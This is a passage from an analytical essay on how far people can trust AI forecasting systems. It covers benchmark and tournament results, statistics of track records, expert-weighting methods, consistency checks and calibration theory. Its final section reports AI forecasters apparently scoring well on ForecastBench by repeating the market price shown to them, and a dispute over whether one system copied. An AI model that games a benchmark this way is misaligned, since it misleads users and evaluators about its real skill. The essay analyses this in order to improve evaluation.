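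The company's evidence that humans forecast better than AI is weak. It reports that AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. A correct forecast of 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.01 over one of 90%, and a single meeting can't show that certainty was justified.

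FutureEval addresses part of the objection. Its professionals make new forecasts each season and can talk to each other, and the bots have drawn level with them too. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier statement that the professionals were winning by a large margin, but that statement is now out of date. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results in September. However, FutureEval doesn't test how well people or bots revise a forecast over months, a skill Good Judgment considers essential to forecasting.

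The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but the results do not seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment has proposed a different contest, with continual updating, a range of time horizons, and questions chosen by people who have real decisions to make.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

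A bot's high place in the Cup calls for some caution because it depends partly on answering most of the questions, which takes a bot little effort. Metaculus's own Claude-based bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

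De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research and analysis, so a bot that matches them in a forecasting contest may forecast better than they could without AI.

### Conditional and causal questions

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen or how large a number will be. People making decisions often want to know what will happen *if* something else does. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before his November essay. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, almost as if they had misunderstood what a condition is. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

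Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what effect her action would have. A funder considering work on the treaty wants to know whether her money would make it more likely. Suppose relations between the two governments have a 20% chance of being good, and the treaty has an 8% chance if they are good and a 0.5% chance if they are not. Suppose also that donors fund the work 80% of the time when relations are good and 20% of the time when they are bad, and that the money makes no difference. The treaty's chances are then 2% overall, but 4.25% given that someone funds the work and 0.94% given that nobody does. This gap exists only because donors fund the work more often when relations are good, so a funder who took it for the effect of her grant would pay for work that doesn't make the treaty more likely.

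The gap disappears if she asks about good and bad relations separately, since the treaty's chances are then the same with and without the money. Alexander describes a more general remedy, in which an AI forecasts every combination of the relevant variables and then compares cases that differ only in the variable of interest. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI needs only some computing time to make them. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

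Such a study is hard to design because researchers cannot rerun history. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. They hope that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and in the world, but nobody has yet established that it is.

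### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have a worse reputation for forecasting AI itself than for any other subject. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), includes a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

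The people closest to the work were also surprised. OpenAI gave an unreleased model all six remaining problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any", the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The model began training only in late August, so nobody forecasting in early summer could have known what it would do.

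One miss at 5% is weak evidence against a forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen, and critics will naturally cite that one. Even if the principal had chosen the question in advance, the miss would settle little. Suppose she thinks it 10% likely that the forecasters are too conservative about AI, so that events they give 5% happen 20% of the time. The miss then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her probability from 10% to 31%. Three misses in a row on unrelated questions would have a ratio of 64 and raise it from 10% to 88%.

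Forecasts have missed repeatedly, mostly by underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares eighteen months of results with forecasts, including his own, which were bolder than most.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
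| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

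These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he aimed halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, which raised both test scores and revenue. All five results would exceed a sound forecaster's medians one time in 32 if the forecaster's errors were independent, but one time in six if they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The table is therefore evidence of perhaps one or two large mistakes rather than five.

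It is more telling that forecasters kept making the mistake after they had seen AI advance faster than predicted. The researchers gave their answers in December 2024, Todd made most of his formal forecasts from August 2025, and the 5% dates from summer 2026. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for the faster trend. According to Alexander, some experts still deny that AI is a special problem for forecasters.

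Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace it predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real work. At an 80% success rate, one such extrapolation gives a task length 33 times the one OpenAI found inside the company. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or national income yet. A principal who moved every forecast about AI toward faster change would therefore make some more accurate and others less accurate.

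It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI advisors. Todd scores forecasts made by people, and the main evidence about AI forecasters is Alexander's remark that they made the same mistake. A forecaster that underestimates AI could also be wrong about the treaty in either direction, because faster progress might frighten the two governments into an agreement or make each less willing to give up a lead. Alexander had doubted the systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% partly because AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters had. Todd's comparison supports that claim, but the experts were better at predicting the technology, and the treaty depends mostly on diplomacy.

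### Error that nobody can remove

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't pull far ahead of trained people in geopolitics the way it did in chess. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance, which greater intelligence can't foresee.

The Brier score makes the idea precise. Suppose *q* is the best probability that the available evidence can support. A forecaster who says *p* then has an expected score of

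*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Skill can reduce only the second term. If the evidence supports 2% for the treaty, a forecaster who says 2% expects a score of 0.0196, the best anyone can expect. A principal who says 20% expects 0.052, so skill could remove most of her error. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that the second term is already small for trained forecasters.

You can't tell from a forecaster's average score how much of it comes from the unpredictability of the events and how much from the forecaster's errors. A perfect forecaster would score 0.081, the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, if every event had a 9% chance of happening. Someone who gave about a 28% chance to events that anyone with the right information could have ruled out would get the same score.

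The size of the first term also depends on what counts as available evidence. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read the Ethiopian election board's results in Amharic, and de Neufville says that such systems can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. If people can't find or read a document in time, the error from missing it looks like chance to them, but a system that can read it can reduce that error. Narayanan and Kapoor's view can therefore be right only if such documents seldom matter much or people find the important ones anyway.

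Some evidence suggests that even good forecasts can be improved. The AIA Forecaster's forecasts contained information that market prices lacked, so at least some of the market's remaining error was reducible. The improvement might still be small, and the questions covered more than geopolitics. Alexander also met a forecasting company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

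FutureEval's two scores near zero in 2026 are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but we would also see them if the bots were on their way to overtaking the professionals. In the spring, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (3.47). The typical geopolitical question is closer to a yes-or-no question, but Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples, and these scores separate questions by format, not by subject.

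If the bots' score on geopolitical questions stays near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving at other things, the irreducible-error view will look much stronger. A clear and growing lead by the bots would count against it. Metaculus could get evidence sooner by combining the two teams' forecasts. If the combination reliably beat both teams, neither could have reached the limit of predictability.

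Most principals are not professional forecasters, so an advisor can forecast far better than they do even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The median forecast of members of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd.

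## How far does a track record justify trust on a new question?

A principal can use an advisor's past results even if she knows nothing about the subject. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can tell which of two disagreeing experts to believe when judging them seems to require knowledge she lacks. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on that question, but agrees with Goldman that the novice has little hope of settling the disputed issue herself, which leaves her to assess the experts. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) recounts Goldman's view that the experts' past success might be her best evidence.

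A novice often can't tell whether an expert has succeeded. If two mathematicians give different answers to a problem she can't solve, she can't tell by watching them which one is better. Goldman calls such answers esoteric for her because she can't find out whether they are true. If a reliable computer checked them, she could find out, and they would become exoteric.

Even a non-expert can check a forecast once the outcome is known. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. In January even experts could only estimate the chances, but after the deadline anyone could look up the answer. The principal can therefore score an advisor's forecasts without understanding how it made them.

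### How many forecasts does it take?

To find out how far to trust the advisor's forecast of 2%, she could look up every past event to which it gave about 2% and count how many happened. Suppose she is comparing two possibilities, that such events happen 2% of the time, as they should, or that they happen 10% of the time, which is the base rate. In the second case, a forecast of 2% adds no information.

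Each such event that doesn't happen favors the first possibility by a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or 1.09. Each one that does happen favors the second by a ratio of 5, which cancels out about 19 that didn't. If the advisor is in fact calibrated, each forecast adds an average of

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) = 0.0513

to her log-odds that it is. If she starts from even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1, she needs to gain ln 20, or 2.996, which takes about 58 forecasts on average. An advisor that gives about 2% to one question in ten would need roughly 580 questions, or two seasons of the Metaculus tournament.

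Finer distinctions take much longer to establish. The funder with a threshold of 3% would like to know whether events the advisor forecasts at 2% happen 2% or 4% of the time. Telling these rates apart at 20 to 1 takes about 470 such forecasts, or more than five years of tournaments at the same pace.

A record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the probability of failure is *p* for each forecast, the chance of no failures in 100 forecasts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% when *p* is above about 3%. Someone who sees no failures in 100 forecasts can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% level. A single failure raises that limit to 4.7%. With no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of forecasts, so it would take about 3,000 forecasts without a failure to support a forecast of one in a thousand.

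These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. The formula for the effective number of advisors also applies to questions. If the advisor's surprises have a correlation of only 0.05 between questions, 100 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 17 independent ones.

Comparing two good forecasters takes even more questions. In spring 2026, the bot team's average score against the professionals over 99 questions had a 95% interval of plus or minus about 3.6 points. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take 99 × 3.62², or about 1,300 questions. Metaculus would need more than four years to ask the professionals that many. The interval is wide because scores vary so much between questions, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the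 bots' wins were by larger margins. Rankings from short contests can also change quickly. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, but was in 40th place when Alexander checked partway through the summer Cup.

If an advisor forecasts much better than the principal, she can establish that much more easily than she can check its small probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points, with a standard deviation of about 42 points per question. If the advisor leads the principal by the same margin with the same spread, she needs 34 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. She may know within a month or two that she is the worse forecaster, but still not know years later whether events the advisor gives a 2% chance happen 2% or 4% of the time.

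### From tested domains to untested ones

The discussion so far concerns questions like those in the track record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of extrapolating from tests to real forecasting as one of the two main problems in evaluating these systems.

A model with two levels makes the difficulty precise. Suppose the advisor's lead over the principal differs from one domain to another, such as elections, inflation and sports, and that these leads vary around an overall average with a standard deviation of τ. Within each domain, results on single questions vary around that domain's lead with a standard deviation of σ. If the principal has scored *n* questions in each of *J* domains, the variance of her estimate for a domain she hasn't tested is

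τ² + (τ² + σ²/*n*) / *J*

Additional questions in the tested domains reduce only the term σ²/*n*. For example, if σ is 40 points, τ is 8 points, and she scores 25 questions in each of four domains, her typical error about a fifth domain is 9.8 points. With a hundred times as many questions in the same four domains, the error in each domain's average would fall from 8 points to 0.8, but her error about the fifth would fall only to 9.0. Spreading her original 100 questions over twenty domains would do nearly as well, reducing her error about a new domain to 9.1 points.

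The number of domains matters even more because she doesn't know τ. She has to estimate it from how much the tested domains differ, and two or three domains are too few to do that well. In the next table, we assume she has found an average lead of 20 points and a standard deviation of 8 points between domains, with enough questions in each domain to make chance variation within it negligible.

| Domains tested | 95% range for the lead in an untested domain |
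|---|---|
| 2 | −104 to 144 |
| 4 | −8 to 48 |
| 10 | 1 to 39 |
| 20 | 3 to 37 |
| No limit | 4 to 36 |

A principal who has scored the advisor in only two domains can say almost nothing about how it will do in a third, even if she has scored a million questions. Once she has scored it in ten, she can be fairly confident that it will beat her in the next. Some uncertainty about its performance in a new domain will always remain, because domains differ.

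There is only rough evidence about the size of τ for AI forecasters. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four language models 25 questions in each of six categories. Without access to news, GPT-5 got 84% of the geopolitical questions and 52% of the sports questions right, but the geopolitical questions may have been easier. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem. GPT-5 ranged from 12 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in finance to 16 points behind it in entertainment. With so few questions, chance could easily produce differences that large, so the results are compatible with a τ close to zero.

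*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can predict how another model's training will go after seeing the first fifth of it. Scores differed more between stages of training than between most of the forecasting models at any one stage. Skill at predicting loss curves, which track a model's errors, did not carry over to predicting reward curves in reinforcement learning. A principal would therefore learn little about how far to trust an advisor's reward forecasts from its record on losses.

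Skill can also differ between kinds of question within one field. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, gave six general-purpose models questions about scientific advances. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches would succeed, but 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, when predicting whether an advance would happen at all.

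Some of that failure probably comes from the test. Wu and colleagues made some of the questions by altering details of real findings, so a model had to guess which version of a very narrow result would appear. The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. But the researchers had chosen only advances that had already appeared by March 2026, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would tend to predict dates that were too late for events selected this way.

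### Alexander's refusal

The treaty is a harder case than the table suggests, because the table treats an untested domain as a random draw from the same collection as the tested ones, but tournament organizers choose questions that will resolve soon. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), people who practice on short-term questions may pick up habits that fail over longer periods, such as assuming that things change more slowly than one would think. Metaculus encourages this habit in its own bots by prompting them to put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

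The habit can cause large errors in long-range forecasts without showing up in a short-term record. Suppose some change has a 2% chance of happening in any given quarter, and a forecaster assumes 1%. On questions about the next quarter, she is off by only one percentage point, and it would take about 765 of them for the evidence to favor 2% over 1% by 20 to 1. Over ten years, the chance of the change is 55%, but she would say 33%.

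An unprecedented event has no past cases for the principal to count. The nearest substitute is a set of resolved questions about other things that had never happened before, such as whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, which forecasters gave a 5% chance. She would then treat "firsts" as a separate domain and would probably find few examples.

Alexander was therefore right that the systems' record doesn't cover the treaty, and further seasons of ordinary questions would hardly help. But he was wrong to set the forecasts aside for that reason. A lack of evidence about a domain makes the advisor's skill there more uncertain, but it doesn't reduce the best estimate of that skill to zero. The principal's own skill at forecasting unprecedented treaties is just as untested. Alexander's argument would be stronger if skill tends to fall as questions become more unusual, and the poor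 results on conditional questions and scientific advances suggest that it sometimes does. Even so, to stay within one point of her 20% after hearing 2%, the principal would have to be 94% sure that the report was uninformative, and nothing in the evidence supports that much confidence.

Alexander also decided where the track record stopped applying after he saw the forecasts. His question about colds in 2040 was also long-range. FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. He welcomed the agreement and did not object that the question was unusual.

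People can easily redraw domains to suit a conclusion. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, for instance, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes some who expected a score near 90% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, about ten points too high. Someone who wanted to dismiss a forecast about AI could cite either error. A principal can guard against this by writing down in which domains she will trust the advisor, and how much, before she asks it anything.

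### New versions

The track record may also come from an earlier model than the one now answering. Developers replace models every few months, and a newer model may not forecast better. In the spring, Metaculus gave the same prompt to GPT-5.1 and its successor GPT-5.2, each at a high reasoning setting. The older model averaged 11.3 points and the newer one 8.6, although their 95% intervals overlapped so much that either could have been better.

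An old version's record is still some evidence of the new version's skill. Suppose successive versions typically differ in skill by 3 points, and scores vary by 18 points from question to question. Then the old version's record, however long, is worth at most (18/3)², or 36, questions answered by the new version. Once the new version has answered a few hundred questions, the principal can almost ignore the old record.

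A new version of an AI advisor can quickly build a track record on a few hundred short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ranks a new system on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the main leaderboard after 50 days. Questions about the next decade take years to resolve, so no current model has a long-range record.

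### Learning the weights from scores

Goldman didn't give the novice a procedure for turning several experts' records into one belief. Herrmann proposes taking one from machine learning, where researchers call the problem prediction with expert advice. The principal starts by giving each of *N* advisors a weight of 1/*N*, and her forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each outcome she changes the weights. If she measures accuracy by the log score, she multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability *p*ᵢ that it gave to what actually happened, and rescales:

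new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ)

where the sum runs over all *N* advisors. This is Bayes' rule for someone who thinks exactly one advisor has the right probabilities and at first has no idea which.

The principal can treat herself as one of the advisors and weight her own forecasts accordingly. If she says 20%, the advisor says 2%, and they start with equal weights, the combined forecast is 11%. If the event doesn't happen, her weight falls from 50% to 45%, because she gave that outcome 80% and the advisor gave it 98%. After ten such questions without an event, her weight is down to 12%, and the same two forecasts combine to 4.1%. But if the event had happened on the first question, her weight would have risen to 91%.

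The method comes with a guarantee. The denominator in the formula is the probability that the combined forecast gave to the actual outcome. Multiplying these denominators over all the questions so far gives

product of the combined forecast's probabilities = (1/*N*) × sum of the advisors' own products

because the rescaling cancels from one question to the next. The sum on the right is at least as large as the best advisor's product alone. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs, we get

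total log loss of the combined forecast ≤ total log loss of the best advisor + ln *N*

With ten advisors, the total excess is at most 2.3, however many questions there are. If 173 bots all answered 297 yes-or-no questions, as many as in the spring tournament, the total excess would be at most 5.2, which averages to 1.7 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The principal doesn't need to know beforehand which bot will be best, and the bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. For other scores, Herrmann cites a weaker guarantee that the average excess over *T* questions is at most proportional to √(ln *N*/*T*).

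The guarantee compares her only with the best single advisor on her list. When two advisors have separate evidence, a good combination of their forecasts can beat both, but the weights won't converge on it unless she has put it on the list. She can add many such candidates because the bound grows slowly as the list gets longer. If she starts with two advisors and adds eighteen recalibrated or combined versions of their forecasts, the bound rises only from 0.7 to 3.0.

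Herrmann says the method requires the principal to see every forecast in advance, learn every outcome afterwards, and make decisions that don't affect the events. A city choosing between preparing for hurricanes and for heatwaves meets the last condition, because its budget doesn't change the weather. The condition fails for a funder whose grant might bring the treaty closer. She could ask each advisor for one forecast with the grant and another without it, but she would see only one of the two outcomes. Herrmann suggests that methods for handling missing outcomes might help, but leaves the problem open.

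A question doesn't change the weights until it resolves. If the treaty question stays open until 2040, the principal will have to use weights learned from other questions, and these may favor the wrong advisor. Suppose A's log loss averages 0.05 lower than B's on 100 questions about inflation. B's weight falls to 0.7%, and the combined forecast for the treaty is nearly identical to A's, even if B understands diplomacy far better. The bound still holds, because it covers the total over all resolved questions. If she keeps separate weights for each domain, she avoids this mistake but starts again from equal weights on the treaty.

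### Consistency checks

The principal can still test whether an advisor's answers to unresolved questions are consistent with each other, as in the earlier check that its probabilities for a treaty and for no treaty add up to 100%. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in 2023 for AI systems whose decisions people can't grade, and found that GPT-4 failed simple logical checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ten checks and compared the results with forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. The table shows four of the checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to make less accurate forecasts.

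| Check | Requirement | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |

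The conditional check is the most useful of these for the treaty. Suppose the advisor gives a 2% chance of a treaty, a 30% chance of formal negotiations, and a 15% chance of a treaty if there are negotiations. A treaty requires negotiations, so the last two answers imply a 4.5% chance of a treaty (0.30 × 0.15). At least one of the three answers must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. The funder with a threshold of 3% would act differently on 2% and 4.5%.

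One way to measure inconsistency in forecasts is by the risk-free profit a gambler could make from it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. In an especially bad case, a model gave 40% to a range just below zero, 38% to a range just above it, and 82% to the two combined. At those odds, a gambler could buy $1 bets on the two separate ranges for a total of 78 cents, sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 82 cents, and keep the 4 cents whatever the stock did.

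Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models by consistency and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This gives only limited support for using consistency in place of a track record, because the models differed little in accuracy. Their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, even though gamblers could make about a hundred times as much profit from the least consistent model as from the most consistent one. Paleka and colleagues also found a correlation, but they tested only a few forecasters and acknowledge that some of it arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

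Passing the checks doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Any set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability will pass. Andrews and Sarkar point out that this includes the probabilities of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and expected evidence checks. The principal and the advisor could also both pass the conditional check on the treaty with different forecasts. She might give negotiations a 50% chance and the treaty a 40% chance if they happen, which makes 20% for both. The advisor might give 10% and 20%, which makes 2%.

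Removing inconsistencies also doesn't reliably make a forecast more accurate. For the earlier answers of 6% for a treaty and 90% for no treaty, the nearest consistent pair is 8% and 92%. Switching to that pair lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.0008 whether or not there is a treaty. But the principal only wanted the probability of a treaty, and if there is no treaty, 6% was more accurate than 8%.

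Experiments with whole forecasting systems have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to satisfy some consistency checks, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compares methods on forecasts by GPT-5.1. Asking a language model to reconcile related forecasts removed every consistency violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained on resolved questions, which could also read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed most violations and improved the score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was under 3%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) for the finding that training on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced violations, although the training targeted accuracy rather than consistency.

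Simple consistency checks are becoming too easy for models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when the events were connected across days or stocks, so a principal will learn more by asking questions with several logical links in separate conversations.

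She should treat the result of the checks as evidence about whether the advisor has failed on this question. Suppose, as before, that she puts the chance of failure at 20% and that the advisor otherwise has all her evidence. Suppose also that a sound advisor passes a demanding set of checks 90% of the time and a failed one 70% of the time. If the advisor passes, the chance of failure drops only to 16%, and her credence in the treaty falls from 5.6% to 4.9%. If it doesn't pass, the chance of failure rises to 43% and her credence to 9.7%.

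## Can an advisor earn a good record without deserving trust?

A good record supports trust in an advisor only if a less trustworthy advisor would probably have had a worse record. People often check calibration first, but good calibration is weak evidence of trustworthiness because a less trustworthy advisor could easily be well calibrated too.

### Calibration without knowledge

A perfectly calibrated forecaster may still not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day and the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day.

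Less regular weather would not necessarily expose her. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, as long as she chooses her forecasts partly at random.

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, an adversary, called Nature in the literature, could always defeat her by working out each forecast in advance and making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Her forecasts below 50% would then always be too low, and the rest would always be too high. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual version of the problem, in which Nature sees everything except the forecaster's random choices.

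Foster later found a short proof, which runs roughly as follows. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. For each one, she keeps a tally of the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it implied. If she has said 30% on 20 days and it rained on 8 of them, the tally for 30% is 8 − 6, or +2. If she has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 5, the tally for 40% is 5 − 8, or −3. The tally for 0% can never be negative and the tally for 100% can never be positive, so she can always find either a tally of zero or two neighboring forecasts where the tally goes from positive to negative, as it does here. She then picks between the neighbors at random, weighting each by the size of the other's tally. In this example, she says 30% with probability 3/5 and 40% with probability 2/5.

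Rain would make the tally for 30% worse and the tally for 40% better, and a dry day would do the reverse. The weather can't depend on which forecast she will pick, so the harm and the benefit nearly cancel. In this example, the sum of the squared tallies increases by an average of 0.68 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. She would be badly calibrated only if the tallies grew in proportion to the number of days, and then the sum of their squares would grow much faster than these small daily increases allow. The ten-point gaps between forecasts leave a small error, which she can shrink by using a finer grid.

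In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and someone who knows the true probabilities passes it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on any sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If Nature had to announce its method first, including any random element, the forecaster could calculate the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a finite game of this kind, it makes no difference which side announces its random method first. So some random method of forecasting does equally well even when Nature knows the method and the forecaster knows nothing about Nature.

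A test can exclude ignorant forecasters only if it sometimes excludes informed ones too. For example, an examiner might pass anyone with a Brier score below 0.2. A person who knows that a coin is fair can't score better than 0.25 on its tosses, so she fails despite knowing all there is to know about them.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart nevertheless recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. This is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far forecasts are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes still vary among questions given the same forecast. Lower is better for both. The earlier forecaster who always said 10% scored 0 for calibration and 0.090 for refinement, while the one who said 40% before every event and 30% otherwise scored 0.117 for calibration and 0 for refinement. With a long enough record, a principal can remove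 the second forecaster's error by recalibrating, but not the first's. Good calibration is therefore easier to fake than good refinement, and the principal needs it less.

This doesn't imply that AI systems forecast by keeping tallies. The method also requires the forecaster to see outcomes between forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the benchmark releases 500 questions at once and collects every forecast within a day, so an entrant can't adjust to outcomes during a round. An entrant could still look calibrated by giving the base rate.

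### Testing one forecaster against another

An ignorant forecaster is easier to detect when an informed one answers the same questions. In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the other has said. Suppose two advisors are each perfectly calibrated on their own, but the first always says 10%, while the second says 2% half the time and 18% half the time. When the second says 18%, the event happens 18% of the time, so the first advisor fails the check because its 10% is too low on those questions. The second passes because the first always says 10%, so taking that forecast into account doesn't change the second's calibration.

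Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, also in 2008, used a simpler test, which favors whichever forecaster gave the higher probability to what actually happened. In the same example, the informed advisor reaches a 20-to-1 lead after about 74 questions on average. An ignorant forecaster can pass this test only by giving almost the same forecasts as the informed advisor on almost every question, which it can do if it sees the advisor's forecasts first.

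### Repeating the market price

Entrants to ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive the current price or crowd forecast along with each market question. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model, had mostly repeated the price. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute ranked Cassi AI's system above the superforecasters on market questions and Good Judgment suspected the system of copying. Good Judgment noted that in the Financial Times test on interest rates, the AI system's explanation for one forecast cited heavy reliance on market trackers.

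In August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* how well pure copying would score. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of a market question by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Entrants see a price that is ten days older. The figures below use the benchmark's usual scale, where always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
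|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (typical) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (typical) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who repeats the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did little better than someone who always says 50% when they didn't have the price. Having it improved their scores by more than 16 points, but they would have done even better by copying it exactly.

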